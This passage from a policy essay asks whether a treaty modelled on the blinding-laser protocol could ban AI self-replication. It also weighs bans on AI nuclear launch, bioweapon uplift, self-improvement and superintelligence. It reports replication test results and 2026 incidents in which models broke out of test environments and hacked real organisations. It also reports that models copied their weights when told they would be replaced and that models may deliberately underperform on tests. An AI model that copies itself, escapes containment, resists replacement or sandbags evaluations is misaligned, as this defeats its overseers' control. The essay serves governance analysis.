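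Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, dismissed the warning. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had been instructed to spread, and that the devices required no password. The researchers accept the point about passwords, describe their results as an upper bound, and say they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

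Kurtzer is right about what the test left out, but the result is still meaningful. The test established that one available model can find devices, copy itself and start working models when nothing blocks access. It did not measure how many real devices are that easy to enter, but the number is unlikely to be zero. Anthropic recommended making devices harder to infect while also preparing for "a world where they are here to stay", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

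### How the choice of test changes the verdict

Suppose a regulator counts a model as able to replicate if it succeeds at least half the time. Anthropic's first safety policy used a similar threshold, an overall success rate of 50 per cent on a list of tasks. Whether Qwen3.5-122B meets the regulator's threshold depends on which task the regulator sets and how many attempts it allows.

Air and colleagues found that the model gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of runs, or about 30 of 47. In nine of those runs, it then produced a working copy. Its success rate might have been about 9 in 30 if the researchers had given it access to the target, as the Fudan team did. In a stricter version, the model also had to launch the copy's attack on the next target, which the researchers' software otherwise did. It succeeded in 2 of 32 runs.

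The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, where p is the success rate for a single attempt. This formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it overestimates the chance for a model that keeps making the same mistake.

| What the model must do | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 64%: pass | Over 99.9%: pass |
| Copy itself, with access already given | 30%: fail | 97%: pass |
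| Break in and copy itself | 19%: fail | 88%: pass |
| Break in, copy itself and launch the next attack | 6%: fail | 48%: fail |

The same model therefore passes four of these eight tests and fails four. The percentages exclude the 77 of its 124 runs in which the model refused to take part. Counting those runs as failures would reduce the 19 per cent to 7. Refusals matter if the test is meant to show what a model will do for an ordinary user, but much less if the concern is that someone may retrain it to stop refusing.

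RepliBench, by Air and colleagues, also allowed ten attempts at each task family, and reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20. Allowing several attempts can be more realistic than allowing one, because a real replicator might find thousands of possible targets and need only one success. In a guarded network, however, a failed attempt might alert people who would stop the next one.

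For a population of copies to grow, each copy must produce more than one new copy on average before someone removes it. At a success rate of 19 per cent, this takes more than five attempts per copy, and at 6 per cent more than sixteen. A test against an undefended machine does not show whether a copy would last that long. Small samples add to the uncertainty, because with 2 successes in 32 runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent.

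### Replication in company safety frameworks

In their published safety frameworks, AI companies state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. OpenAI and Anthropic gave replication a prominent place in theirs at first and later reduced its role.

Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the second version of Anthropic's policy, in 2024, made the ability a "checkpoint" that did not in itself require ASL-3, and the third, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. The word "checkpoint" suggests that Anthropic had come to see replication as a sign that more dangerous forms of autonomy might be near, rather than as dangerous enough by itself to require ASL-3.

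In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking autonomous replication as a risk that could hold up a release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists it among the new "Research Categories", along with deliberate underperformance on tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes these as abilities that could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it was still developing ways to measure replication and working out how it might lead to harm.

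The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it is a mistake to defend only against dangers one can describe in detail, especially when the danger is an autonomous system. OpenAI's position is easier to defend for a model that cannot get beyond its own servers, since copying harms nobody directly and a company has to decide where to spend its effort. But two of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability now look easier to meet than they did in April 2025. Air and colleagues have measured the ability to replicate from end to end, and their results make it more plausible that someone could release a replicating system on purpose. Irreversibility is another reason to track replication, because safeguards adopted after the copies have spread may come too late.

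### The break-ins of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked another company. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), covered four cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

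These incidents are better evidence about breaking in than any laboratory test, because nobody had weakened the targets for an experiment. They also cast doubt on the assumption that the owners of a real system would quickly notice an intruder. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). Dividing the three incidents by the 141,000 runs would not give a success rate, because most of those runs may never have been able to reach a real target.

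The break-ins do not show that Claude could replicate. A model that enters a company's network has found a possible place for a copy, but it still needs its own weights, a machine that can run them and a way to keep the copy active. The break-ins are also not evidence that the models were trying to spread. Anthropic concluded that they had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. The difference between recklessness and trying to spread matters when judging how close a model is to replicating without being asked.

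Some evidence about models' willingness to replicate comes from experiments. Air and colleagues cite one in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure, after researchers gave them access to a computer cluster. In another, models told they would be replaced sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server. Researchers designed both situations to provoke such behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would occur in normal use.

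In an Anthropic experiment reported in August 2026, Claude agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another, but this was not replication of Claude. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, with conflicting instructions about how to rewrite a shared program. Malware that copies itself is an ordinary computer worm, which programmers have been writing for decades. It would replicate Claude only if it copied Claude's weights to another machine and started them there.

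## Could a treaty ban autonomous replication?

Several AI proposals by scientists, campaigners and lawmakers mention self-replication. Some would forbid it, while others would only have companies or officials assess it. None of these proposals is a treaty article, but drafters could model one on the laser protocol's ban on weapons designed for a particular purpose, or on its duty to take precautions with other lasers.

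### Proposals that name replication

Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on the dangers of advanced AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines, or absolute limits, one of which would rule out any system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This limit covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

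The scientists also suggested how to enforce the limits. Governments would register the largest or most capable models, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. The group presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The statement was not binding, but its idea spread. A year later, the World Economic Forum (2025) gave "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour that red lines should prohibit.

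The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese company Z.ai has also signed. Its GLM-5.2 model later spread across all eight simulated devices in Anthropic's tests.

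One of the campaign's example red lines would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". But the campaign does not endorse any specific red line, so its signatories have not committed to banning replication by signing.

The organisers had hoped that a UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026 would lead to clear, verifiable limits. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the next session is in May 2027, after the campaign's deadline. The United States has also rejected "centralized global governance" of AI. Segerie, one of the campaign's two lead organisers, argues that this position leaves room for some international rules, because President Trump has offered to develop an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. But that offer is to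 use AI to police another technology, so it is weak evidence that the United States would accept limits on AI itself.

On 21 September 2026, leaders including those of Germany, Canada and Singapore signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They ask UN members to explore an institution that could verify standards and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement does not mention replication, and the published list of signatories includes neither the United States nor China.

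Three days later, the groups behind the Global Call responded with *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026). It asked governments to open negotiations and to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, until it can be done safely. The Beijing scientists had put copying and improvement in the same red line, but the new statement named only improvement. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reported that US Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed.

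Official texts that name replication mostly treat it as a risk to assess. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, lists "capabilities to self-replicate" among the possible sources of serious risk. Companies following the code must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so one may sell a model that can replicate if it judges its safeguards good enough. The code is also optional. Companies may show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

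Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a US bill that would likewise have officials analyse "self-replication capabilities" when they recommend a permanent system of oversight.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closer to regulating replication itself. It would let the government order a company to shut down a model after a "loss-of-control scenario", such as a model pursuing a goal nobody intended and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, which it would need to copy itself. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). In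 August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass it that year (CNBC, 2026).

### A ban on systems designed to replicate

Article 1 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) could be adapted to AI like this:

> States shall not use or transfer AI systems specifically designed, as their sole function or as one of their functions, to make working copies of themselves on other computers and keep those copies running without human permission.

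The obvious target is malicious software that carries a small AI model from one computer to the next. Investigators who captured a specimen could read its code and instructions, which would probably make its purpose clearer than that of a captured laser. But the software's author could claim to be the human who gave permission, so the article would have to require permission from whoever controls the computer receiving the copy.

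That change would also protect ordinary cloud services. When demand rises, a company's software may start more copies of a model without anyone approving each one. These copies are authorised because the company controls or rents the computers and has approved the process in advance.

A treaty modeled on the laser protocol would permit a general coding agent that could replicate, as long as nobody had designed it to do so, just as the protocol permits a tank rangefinder that can burn a retina. This exemption is more worrying for AI because a coding agent, unlike a rangefinder, can act on its own.

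Design purpose is also harder to determine for AI than for lasers, because a short instruction can give a general model a new purpose. Palisade Research's chain of copies began when researchers gave a general model, Qwen3.6-27B, a harness and one instruction. The article permits the "AI system" if that term means only the weights, but if it also covers the harness and the instruction, the researchers built a banned system from parts that were each legal.

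They could answer that they controlled every computer in the chain. The same defense would cover a model built to replicate inside a sealed test, since everyone responsible for the computers has agreed to the test. But its makers might violate the ban on transfer if they sent the model to another laboratory to check their results, even though a regulator would probably want such checks.

People who download and copy openly published weights would also be outside the ban, because they do the copying themselves. The article would therefore prohibit malware, which criminals already write despite national laws against it, but not the general models that prompted the proposals. It would add to those laws by forbidding governments' intelligence services to release such software or supply it to others.

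### A ban on the ability

The Beijing scientists and the Global Call campaign chose different wording. Their phrases "able to" and "capable of" refer to what a system can do, whatever its makers intended. A treaty version would need a test:

> States shall prohibit the development and deployment of any AI system that, in an agreed test, makes a working copy of itself on another computer in at least half of its attempts.

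This would cover the coding agent, the most important case that a ban based on design purpose leaves out. But the result would depend on which test the parties agreed to use, as the conflicting results for Qwen3.5-122B show.

Whether a model passes the test also depends on its tools. BGR reported that the models in one of Fudan University's replication studies could not have copied themselves without a harness. A company could pass the test by submitting a model with poor tools, and customers could add better ones later. To prevent this, testers would have to try hard to bring out everything the model could do, which the EU code calls "model elicitation". They would also have to watch for models that recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

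The proposals also require that replication be impossible without human approval, which is difficult to build into a system. A model that can copy itself when told to also has the skills to do so without being told, so it has to be stopped by a barrier, such as training to refuse or a locked server. Such barriers may be strong on a company's own servers, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. A strict reading of the Beijing wording would therefore prohibit publishing the weights of any model skilled enough to replicate.

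The same wording requires human "assistance" as well as approval. Taken literally, this would forbid a cloud service from starting copies automatically, even with its owner's standing permission. The Global Call dropped "assistance", which makes its version more workable.

A ban on the ability to self-replicate would also miss some malware. An ordinary computer worm might carry a small model that writes convincing messages to victims. The worm would copy the model from machine to machine, but the model might be unable to copy anything itself, so the package would pass if the model were tested alone. The worm's author would also be unlikely to submit it for testing.

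Researchers who built a replicating model for a sealed test would need an exemption, because they would be developing what the treaty forbids. If a published model turned out to pass the test, a government could stop its developer from distributing it but could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

Proving that a model cannot replicate is harder than proving that it can, because a failed test shows only that the model did not manage the task with the tools and number of attempts it was given. The Beijing scientists wanted developers to show that their models could not replicate, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Under an equivalent rule for lasers, the maker of a rangefinder would have had to show that the device could not blind anyone, which was impossible for many of the rangefinders in service in 1995.

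### A ban on unauthorised copying

Governments more often prohibit actions than abilities. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined AI rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Prohibitions on what someone does with an AI system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. A treaty that followed this habit might read:

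> States shall make the operator of an AI system liable if the system starts a copy of itself on another computer without the consent of both the operator and whoever controls that computer.

Both the computer's owner and the system's operator must consent. If the owner's consent were enough, a system that earned money and rented a server would break no rule, since the cloud company would have accepted its payment. Criminals could authorise their own malware if only the operator had to agree.

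This rule handles most of the five cases sensibly. A cloud service has both consents. A sealed test does too, unless the model gets out and starts a copy on a stranger's computer. Malware lacks the victim's consent. The coding agent is legal as long as it stays where it is, so companies could keep selling it. The rule does not cover people who copy published weights by hand, because the system did not start the copy.

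The operator would be liable even if it did not intend the copy. Otherwise the rule would fail in the case that worries people most, when a system replicates without being told to. Strict liability gives companies a reason to guard against such accidents, but it cannot stop a copy that is already running. If that copy makes further copies, there may be no identifiable operator to punish. Schwab and colleagues observe that when prohibitions apply to conduct, "enforcement waits on harm". A government can ban further sales of an ordinary product after an accident, but it may not have time to act against a system that is still spreading.

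The AI Kill Switch Act has some of the same features. It would count a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, so officials could intervene before any copying took place. But the clause would apply only if the model was pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, so it might not cover a model whose operator ordered it to spread.

The bill also covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, and only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A criminal with a small open-weight model would be far below both limits. Companies would have fifteen days to report an incident, whereas Palisade's chain of copies reached its fourth computer in less than three hours.

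Another problem is that the bill exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment but does not define other structured testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a company in the same position could argue that the whole incident was exempt. A treaty should end the exemption when a system reaches a computer outside the test, whatever the testers had planned.

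Outsiders could check compliance with a ban on autonomous replication by examining the affected computers, whose owners have a reason to complain. A working copy also leaves a large file of weights and uses a noticeable amount of power and memory. Still, two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into during tests in 2026 had not noticed the break-ins, so some violations would go unreported.

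### A duty to take precautions

An AI version of the laser protocol's Article 2 could say:

> States shall take all feasible precautions to prevent AI systems from copying themselves to other computers without authorisation. Such precautions shall include testing, protection of model weights and other practical measures.

Governments could apply this duty to all five cases without banning any of them outright. The developer of a coding agent would test it for replication and limit its access to its own weights. Researchers would have to keep their test network sealed. Anyone planning to publish a model's weights would assess the model first, because nobody could recall the weights later. Governments could counter malware by making vulnerable devices more secure and helping owners remove infections.

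The word "feasible" would be a weakness in a treaty on autonomous replication. Under Article 2 of the laser protocol, armies may weigh military needs when deciding which precautions are feasible, and governments would probably weigh the costs to their AI companies in the same way. Two states could then adopt very different rules and both claim to comply.

Inspectors could at least confirm that a government had passed a law and that companies had carried out tests. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can audit. It is easier for an audit to show that a company followed a procedure than that the procedure works. Few governments require such procedures. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample that legally requires developers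 to evaluate their models.

A duty to maintain an off switch, which the AI Kill Switch Act would also impose, would only partly help, because a company can stop a model on its own servers but not a copy that has left them.

| Case | Ban by design purpose | Ban on the ability | Ban on unauthorised copying | Duty to take precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent able to replicate | Permitted | Banned if it passes the test | Permitted until it copies itself | Permitted with safeguards |
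| Cloud service starting authorised copies | Permitted | Depends on the test | Permitted | Permitted |
| Model built to replicate in a sealed test | Probably permitted, but not its transfer | Banned without an exemption | Permitted unless it gets out | Permitted if contained |
| Malware carrying a small model | Banned | Often missed | Banned | States must try to prevent it |
| People copying published weights | Permitted | Publication banned if the model passes the test | Permitted | Publisher must assess the model first |
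| What outsiders must examine | Training records, code and instructions | The model, with good tools | Affected computers and operators' logs | Laws, test reports and security measures |

### How far the comparison with lasers holds

Autonomous replication resembles blinding lasers in that hardly anyone openly wants it, which should help a ban. Senior American officers saw little use for blinding lasers in 1995. No AI company today advertises a model that escapes and copies itself, since such a model would embarrass its maker, and few companies could name a commercial use for unauthorised copies.

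An intelligence service might still secretly want a program that finds its own way through an enemy's computers and adapts as it goes. Norinco printed a leaflet for its laser because it hoped to sell it to armies, but the buyers and builders of a replicating cyberweapon would have strong reasons to hide it.

Most people can understand the danger of a machine that copies itself without permission, just as they can understand the danger of a weapon that blinds. But negotiators in Vienna had to decide how much sight a person must lose to count as blind, and testers of AI models disagree about more basic questions, such as whether a copy on the same computer counts as replication.

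A bigger difference is that the ability to replicate comes with general competence. The United States could give up the LCMS and keep its rangefinders because they were separate devices. A model replicates using skills that customers pay for. Developers may be able to train it to refuse to copy itself, but removing those skills would make it a worse product.

A company may also produce the ability by accident and discover it only afterwards. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was trying to complete its assigned task, according to DW, and OpenAI had not designed it for such attacks. A rule based on designers' intentions could miss such dangerous behaviour.

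Private companies develop AI models, whereas the laser protocol mainly restrains armies. The Pentagon could end the LCMS programme with an order. To comply with an AI treaty, a government would have to regulate companies whose products its economy and armed forces may depend on, as well as people who run downloaded models at home.

A single violation could also do much more damage than a violation of the laser ban. An army that secretly used a blinding laser would injure the people it aimed at, and there would be no new injuries once the soldiers stopped firing. A replicating AI system might keep spreading after its operator wanted it to stop.

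Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 100 organisations had a 1 per cent chance of accidentally releasing such a system in a given year. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A treaty that halved each organisation's risk would reduce this to 39 per cent. Halving the number of illegal laser attacks would prevent about half of the injuries, but a 39 per cent chance of a release would still be a considerable danger if one release were enough to cause lasting harm. One release would be enough only if the copies spread faster than people removed them. Even so, the example shows why negotiators could more easily accept a ban without inspections for lasers than for replication.

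The strongest case is for a treaty that bans unauthorised copying and requires precautions against it. Legitimate companies would give up little, because customers do not want models that install themselves on other people's computers. The break-ins of 2026 have made the danger easier to believe, much as Norinco's leaflet did for lasers, and no replicating system is yet known to have become established. Governments also need each other's help. Palisade's chain crossed three borders, and no single country could have legally seized all four computers. A treaty could settle in advance who must report an outbreak and who must shut down the copies. It might also create a stigma before anyone had a programme to defend. Stigma seems to have done much to end the American laser programme years before the United States was legally bound.

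Sceptics can reply that a treaty against deliberate release would not ban the capability. States would readily agree to it because few admit to wanting deliberate release, but the general models able to replicate would stay on sale. A ban on the ability itself would cover those models, but it would also prohibit some of the most useful AI products. It would no longer be preventive either, because some open-weight models have already copied themselves in Palisade's tests. The laser negotiators had an easier choice because the narrow ban they could agree on still covered the weapons that had alarmed them.

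This objection is convincing against the capability bans suggested in Beijing and by the Global Call. It is weaker against rules on copying and precautions, which could reduce accidents and speed up the response to them even if the ability stayed legal. The United States and China would have to join for such rules to reach most frontier developers. Other countries could still help if those two stayed out, because a replicating system needs computers to run on, and many of those would be on their territory.

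## Other AI capabilities proposed for a ban

Autonomous replication is hard to ban because it uses skills that customers pay for. Other proposed bans vary widely in how much they would require giving up. A government could keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons and lose almost nothing. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would stop much of the leading companies' current work. Proposals about biological weapons and self-improving AI fall between these extremes.

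### Launching nuclear weapons

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Their statement contained no definitions or provisions for inspection, and it was not legally binding. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but Assembly resolutions do not bind states either.

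President Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", a term the White House said the two leaders had agreed on at an earlier summit, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

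Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers any major military action. It is also weaker, because he spoke of a person being "involved", and someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The difference in wording would matter for some arrangements a nuclear state might consider. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

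| Arrangement | "Human control over the decision" (2024) | A human "involved" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A computer warns of an attack and the president decides | Permitted | Permitted |
| AI recommends a launch and an officer has one minute to agree | Disputed | Permitted |
| Leaders switch on a system that will retaliate if they are killed | Disputed | Arguably permitted |
| AI may launch at any time on its own judgement | Prohibited | Prohibited |

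The third arrangement has a precedent in a system, often called Dead Hand, that the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to pass on a launch order if an attack had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to act. A government that fears such an attack has some reason to automate its response.

Even a strict rule that humans must make nuclear launch decisions would allow AI to shape the information they rely on. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm. If he had believed it and his superiors had retaliated, a computer's mistake would have caused a human decision to launch.

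Outsiders could hardly check compliance with a rule that a person must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the openness that reassures a rival can also reveal a country's weaknesses, and no nuclear state is likely to let inspectors read its launch software. But they also find that agreements work better when they are simple and need few participants. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rule is almost as simple as a ban on poison gas.

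Of these four candidates, the nuclear commitment most resembles the laser ban. It is narrow, it concerns something no state is known to have adopted in full, and it does not restrict useful technology. Leaders also have little wish to let a machine decide to launch, just as senior American officers had little wish to blind people. An automated launch system that made a mistake would endanger its owner as well as its target, which gives each state a reason to comply even without inspections. The consequences of failure are less alike, since one mistaken launch could start a nuclear war.

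### Help with making biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it bans by purpose, as the later convention on chemical weapons does, and does not list specific germs. Its first article prohibits states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it has to show a peaceful need for a tonne. The same article bans equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Defining the ban by purpose also lets it cover engineered organisms that nobody could have listed in 1972.

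As with lasers, outsiders struggle to prove what biological research is intended for. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. States spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

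The Biological Weapons Convention's purpose test suits an AI model less well than a stock of anthrax. The type and amount of anthrax are evidence of what the owner intends, but a model's weights are not, because a vaccine designer and someone planning an attack can use the same model, and both may ask it how a virus escapes the immune system. The model as a whole has an obvious peaceful justification, so it would almost always be legal under the convention's wording.

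The test makes more sense if it applies to each request. A company would have to refuse help that had no peaceful justification, which means judging a stranger's purpose from a few lines of text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives a million biology questions a day and that ten come from people planning a weapon. A filter that blocks 95 per cent of the dangerous questions and 1 per cent of the others would block nine or ten dangerous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about one blocked question in a thousand would be dangerous.

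Companies could reduce the burden on legitimate researchers by checking who their users are and giving recognised laboratories fuller answers. This would come close to the convention's approach, since a vaccine laboratory's registration, staff and equipment are evidence of its purpose. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody monitors the questions users ask, so a rule for published models would have to limit what they can do, whatever their users' purposes.

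An uplift study can measure how much a model helps people with a task by comparing the results of people who use the model with those of people who don't. A treaty could ban the publication of models that improve the results by more than an agreed amount. The parties would need to agree on harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. They would also need to agree on whether to recruit novices or trained biologists, because a model that helped novices a great deal might add little to what an expert already knew.

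The ban would not require governments to give up any lawful weapon, because the convention already bans the weapons themselves and forbids its parties to help any state acquire them. States therefore have fewer military reasons to resist this ban than a ban on autonomous weapons, but they would have to write most of it as regulation of companies. It would burden researchers whose requests AI models refused unnecessarily, and companies that publish their models' weights.

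### AI that improves itself

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted to prohibit AI that improves itself without human approval, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines uses similar wording. At least one leading developer broadly agrees. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan, 2026). It is difficult to say when such improvement begins.

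Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines "recursive self-improvement" as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic had not built such a system, but in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A treaty could set the threshold for a ban at any of several points as AI development becomes more automated.

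| Where the line might fall | Anthropic in spring 2026 | What a ban would stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of a laboratory's code | Already past it | Ordinary work at the company |
| AI runs experiments toward a goal that people set | Past it in some projects | Much current research |
| AI also chooses the goals | Not reached | Work that may be possible soon |
| AI builds its successor with no human decision | Not reached | Nothing the company was yet doing |

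One project from April 2026 shows how little human work the second stage can involve. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

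Choosing what to work on was harder for Claude. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path and asked its models to suggest a better next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion 64 per cent of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, that figure was only about 20 per cent. Anthropic treats the first result as an early sign of improving judgement, but selecting human mistakes favoured the model.

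The words "without human approval" leave the line unclear, because approval can mean very little. Claude now produces code faster than Anthropic's engineers can review it, and an automated reviewer checks every proposed change. An engineer who approves a thousand changes without reading them has about as much control as a drone pilot with three seconds to veto an attack. On a literal reading, a manager could even approve a year of automated research with one signature.

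Drafters could make the rule more specific by listing the decisions that people must take. For example, a named employee might have to approve each large training run and each new model that takes over research from an older one. An auditor could then check for the approvals and ask what the employee knew when giving them. This would not guarantee good judgement, but different auditors would at least look for the same records.

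Auditors would still need access that companies are reluctant to give. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might have helped competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A rival government has little reason to rely on the findings of an invited evaluator that cannot show its evidence.

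Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that companies could publish regularly: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) turn the third into a way to verify a slowdown. Companies would log every computing job, and auditors would calculate the share that went to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent. They concede that determined cheating would defeat the basic method, but estimate that further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Someone would still have to decide whether teaching a model to find its own mistakes counted as safety work or as making it more capable.

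A ban on AI self-improvement would require giving up far more than the laser ban did, because companies want faster research and governments want their own companies to lead. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warns that training is much easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead.

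Campaigners respond that leaving the matter to companies is worse. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect complain that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and want a common threshold that independent experts verify. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, Brakel (2026), who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, also asks governments to invest in technology for checking how computer chips are used, so that China and the United States could one day make a deal. Stan reports that the bill US Representative Ro Khanna has planned would add criminal penalties.

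### Superintelligence and limits on computation

Lawmakers have also proposed banning superintelligence outright. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would make the ban permanent and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

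A ban on superintelligence has an unusual problem of definition. Inspectors could test whether a machine surpassed people at everything only after someone had built it, and by then the ban would have failed. Drafters therefore need something they can measure earlier, and they usually choose the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

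In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on this measure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and supervises smaller ones. The table shows the draft's limits alongside two thresholds in existing laws, which Schwab and colleagues describe.

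| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | The draft treaty requires no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The draft treaty requires approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | The draft treaty bans the training |
| Above 10²⁵ | EU law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk |
| Above 10²⁶ | California law classes the model as a frontier model |

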